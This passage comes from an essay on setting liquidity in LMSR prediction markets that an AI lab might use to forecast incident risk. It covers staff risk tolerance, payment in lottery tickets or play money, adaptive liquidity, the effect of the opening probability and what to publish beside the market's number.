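Dudík and colleagues advise setting b in proportion to the traders' total risk tolerance. They treat that total as the cash on the traders' side of the market, because at given prices a trader spends an amount proportional to his risk tolerance. The market maker's cash is its worst-case loss, which is proportional to b.

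Setting b to $556 would hold the opening probability to a tenth of the weight. It would also cut the loss bound to about $3,840, and ten employees who believe the probability is 1% would settle at 0.80%. But even a risk-neutral Ana would earn only about $8. To pay her $500 while holding the opening probability to a tenth of the weight, the lab would need about 640 traders like these on the incident question, or 59 on the conditional question if an escape were certain.

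A lab with ten traders could keep b at $556 and pay for effort separately. Paying each trader $500 a year for studying the evidence and trading would cost $5,000 a year. This fee would reward taking part rather than being right, so the lab would rely on professional pride to make people careful, as the forecasting tournament did when it gave participants gift certificates.

To use the rule, the lab must also know its traders' risk tolerance in advance. Dudík and colleagues note that organisations usually choose b by simulating a market, but the simulation also has to assume a risk tolerance. A practice market would be a better guide. The lab could let staff bet on whether a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 will be the only red one, and open the price at 0.1% with b = $10,000. Staff would know that the true probability is 1%, so if the price settled at 0.22%, the lab could infer that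 their risk tolerances add up to about $5,000. The test would cost the lab an expected $65. It would not show how staff trade when their shares and careers are at stake.

### Lottery tickets

A lab can also make risk aversion irrelevant by paying people in chances to win a prize. Suppose the prize is $82,200 and the lab gives Ana tickets with a 0.39% chance of winning it. With b worth $35,500, moving the price from 0.1% to 1% uses all her tickets. If an incident happens, she wins the prize for certain, and if not, she has no tickets left. She has therefore swapped a 0.39% chance of the prize for what she believes is a 1% chance. Anyone who wants the prize should accept that trade, however much they dislike risk.

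This works only if each ticket has a fixed chance of winning. In an ordinary raffle, one ticket always wins, so adding tickets lowers each one's chance, and an incident would add many. If ten employees started with 10,000 tickets each and Ana won another 23,026, her chance of winning the raffle would be 27%, instead of the 33% she would have if each ticket kept its original chance.

To lower the number from 1% to 0.5%, Ben would have to stake tickets worth $24,600, about 77 times as much as Ana staked. If the lab gave all ten employees that many tickets, it would expect to pay about $246,000 a year in prizes. If it gave everyone only as many as Ana needed, staff could easily raise the number but hardly lower it.

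Yu and colleagues note, though, that the price may never settle if traders are not risk-averse and keep their own opinions. A lab that paid in tickets would have to either hope that staff learned from one another's trades or publish an average of the price over several weeks.

### Play money

Play money solves Ben's problem, because the lab can hand out as many points as it likes. If b is 10,000 points and each of ten traders has a risk tolerance of 9,000 points, the opening probability has a weight of only 10%. In *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, Othman, Sandholm and colleagues suggest that most LMSR markets are games with virtual currency because anyone who runs one with real money should expect to lose some.

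But people need a reason to care about the points. Koch's staff traded eagerly without prizes, but their questions closed every month. A question about a rare incident might give staff nothing to celebrate for years. If the reward is a top place on a leaderboard, someone far behind has a reason to back long shots whatever they believe. Play money also doesn't guarantee that the opening probability will carry little weight, since prices in Ford's feature markets stayed too close to where they opened.

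### Should b grow with trading?

Choosing a fixed b means guessing how much trading there will be. Bayesian Investor's *Automated Market Makers and Liquidity* (2013), a blog post by a trader in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting markets, argues that fixed liquidity is either too high at the start or too low later. Othman and colleagues similarly point out that under the LMSR, the millionth dollar moves the price as easily as the first, although the market should contain much more information by then.

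Raising b during trading distorts the price unless the lab adjusts the notional starting shares at the same moment, because the log-odds equal the net number of shares divided by b. For example, doubling b from $10,000 to $20,000 without adjusting the shares would raise the displayed probability of an incident from 0.1% to 3.1%.

Othman and colleagues instead make b a fixed fraction, α, of all the shares outstanding, so it rises smoothly with every purchase. The sponsor's largest loss depends only on the starting shares and can be very small, although prices are then jumpy until trading builds up. They prove that no market maker can have all three of the following properties:

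- Its liquidity responds to the volume of trading.
- Its prices always add up to $1.
- The cost of an order doesn't depend on how a trader splits it up.

They give up the second, so a Yes share and a No share together cost more than $1. The excess works like a bookmaker's commission, and they suggest choosing α so that it never exceeds a typical commission of 5% to 20%. Traders can only buy, so anyone who wants to sell Yes shares buys No shares instead. The reason, according to Li and Wortman Vaughan in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, is that if people could sell, a small number of outstanding shares might mean either that hardly anyone had traded or that many people had traded and disagreed.

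The commission keeps some information out of the price. Suppose the maximum commission is 5% and the market's underlying probability of an incident is 1%. By Othman and colleagues' formula, a Yes share costs 1.2 cents and a No share 99.2 cents, so nobody who puts the risk between 0.8% and 1.2% has a reason to trade. With a maximum of 20%, that range widens to 0.2% to 1.8%. The cheapest possible Yes share would then cost 0.21 cents, so the market couldn't open at 0.1%. Li and Wortman Vaughan show that every adaptive market maker of this kind must leave such a range, and that designs with more potential for profit lose more information.

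For ten employees, the benefit would be tiny. With a 5% maximum, each share sold adds 3.6 cents to b. If b started at $500 and each person bought 100 shares, b would grow by $36. The design makes more sense for public markets, where nobody knows whether ten people or ten thousand will trade.

Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, let liquidity fall as well as rise. Their market maker blends several cost functions, each with its own level of liquidity, and changes the blend after every trade. The aim is to balance how far trades move the price against how much the sponsor could lose, not to make forecasts more accurate. The sponsor's loss stays bounded, but traders pay a fee whenever a change in the blend would otherwise let them profit without risk. They acknowledge that such fees can make very small trades unprofitable,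 which could rule out Ana's $1.16 purchase. They tested the design only in simulations.

### Changing b on a timetable

The lab could also decide in advance how liquidity will change during the year. Moallemi and colleagues derive a formula that sets liquidity over time based on how much the sponsor is willing to have lost, on average, by each date.

In one of their examples, the sponsor expects to lose a quarter of its money by the time the question closes. To spread that loss evenly over time, the sponsor gradually withdraws liquidity and has 71% of the original amount left halfway through. To take two-thirds of the loss in the first half, the sponsor starts with twice as much liquidity and has 31% left at the halfway point. The second schedule would suit a lab that wants early warnings.

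The formula requires the sponsor to know how quickly information will arrive, but a lab can't predict when its staff will discover a dangerous capability.

Cutting b later wouldn't remove the opening probability's influence on the number either. If the ten employees have settled at 0.13% and the lab then lowers b without changing the price, nobody trades, because they already own as many shares as they want at that price. The number stays at 0.13% until new evidence arrives, when the price moves further than it would have under the old b.

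### Correcting the published number

A lab could correct the final number by removing the opening probability's weight from it. This would turn the $500 market's 0.13% back into the 1% that all ten employees believe, but it would also multiply every movement in the log-odds by about eight. Someone who spent $6 to raise the price from 0.13% to 0.15% would raise the corrected number from 1% to 2.6%.

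Wrong guesses about the traders' total risk tolerance also cause larger errors than they did with b = $10,000. If the true total is $5,000, guessing $10,000 gives an estimate of 0.37%, and guessing $2,500 gives 7.1%. The worst error would come from treating a risk-neutral trader as risk-averse. If a single risk-neutral employee had moved the price to 1%, the formula would give a 99.999% chance of catastrophe.

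On the conditional question with b = $3,250, the same two mistakes about risk tolerance would give corrected numbers of 25% and 42% instead of 30%. A correction is therefore reasonable when the opening probability has a moderate weight, but not when it has most of the weight, because the corrected number then depends mainly on the lab's guess about its traders' risk tolerance.

### Who should choose the opening probability?

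The opening probability has a weight of 88%, so whoever chooses it largely determines the result. Managers could lower the final estimate without pressuring anyone or interfering with trades. If they opened the $500 market at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, ten employees who all believed the probability was 1% would raise it only to 0.018%.

In theory, a dishonest opening probability costs the sponsor money, because the sponsor pays traders to correct it. But managers who believed the probability was 1% and opened the market at 0.1% would add at most about $500 to the lab's expected bill, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a release.

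A deliberately cautious opening would cause the opposite error. If the market opened at 5% and everyone believed 1%, the price would settle at 4.1% under the formula. Even a risk-neutral employee would have to deposit about $57,000 to bring the price down to 1%.

The staff could set the opening probability through an anonymous survey. If the market opens at the average of their log-odds, the opening no longer biases the result, whatever b is. But people who plan to trade gain by giving an estimate lower than they believe. If nine employees answer 1% and Ana, who agrees with them, writes 0.1%, the market opens at 0.80%, and she can expect to earn about $9 by moving it to 1%. If all ten do the same, the first to trade can expect to earn $500. The lab could avoid this by surveying people who won't trade, or by asking an outside panel or an AI forecaster. Whoever sets the opening probability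 should record their reasons before trading opens and have no say in whether the lab releases the model.

A lab could also measure how much the opening probability matters by dividing its staff at random between two markets, one opened at 0.1% and the other at 1%. With b = $10,000 and five employees in each market, all believing 1%, the first would settle at 0.16% and the second would stay at 1%. The final gap in log-odds is 80% of the original gap, so the opening probability has a weight of 80%. The lab can calculate this without knowing anyone's risk tolerance. However, the method needs two subsidies, and the groups mustn't see each other's prices. The groups also need similar beliefs and attitudes to risk, which random assignment may not produce with only five people in each.

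With some market makers, opening at a low probability keeps part of the subsidy out of the pool. Shabashev describes this problem for the constant-product rule. A sponsor with $100 first turns it into 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares. To open at 0.1%, it can put all the Yes shares into the pool but only a tenth of one No share, and it keeps the other 99.9 No shares as a bet that no incident will happen. Manifold Markets instead builds the opening probability into the pricing formula, so the whole subsidy goes into the pool.

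### What to publish beside the number

Dudík and colleagues' three sources of error are a useful guide to what readers need.

| Source of error | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The traders' beliefs are wrong | How many people traded, which teams they came from, how many had seen the same evidence, and how many own company stock |
| The market maker holds the price back | b, the opening probability, who chose it and why, and the corrected number for several plausible levels of risk tolerance |
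| The price hasn't settled | The date and size of recent trades, and the average price over the past month as well as the latest one |

The report should also include the exact wording of the question, the name of the judge and any decision the lab has tied to the number. If a high price would halt a release, readers need to know that some traders may have been trying to cause or prevent the halt.

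The amount people spent is especially informative. In the $500 market, the ten employees who moved the number from 0.1% to 0.13% would have spent a total of $11.72. A board member who saw this total would be less likely to treat 0.13% as the considered judgement of the lab's experts, even though the lab had committed $245,500 to the market.

Some of these details could identify people in a small team, so the lab could give the full record to an outside auditor and publish ranges instead, such as "between five and fifteen traders". It should always publish b and the opening probability, because they don't identify anyone.
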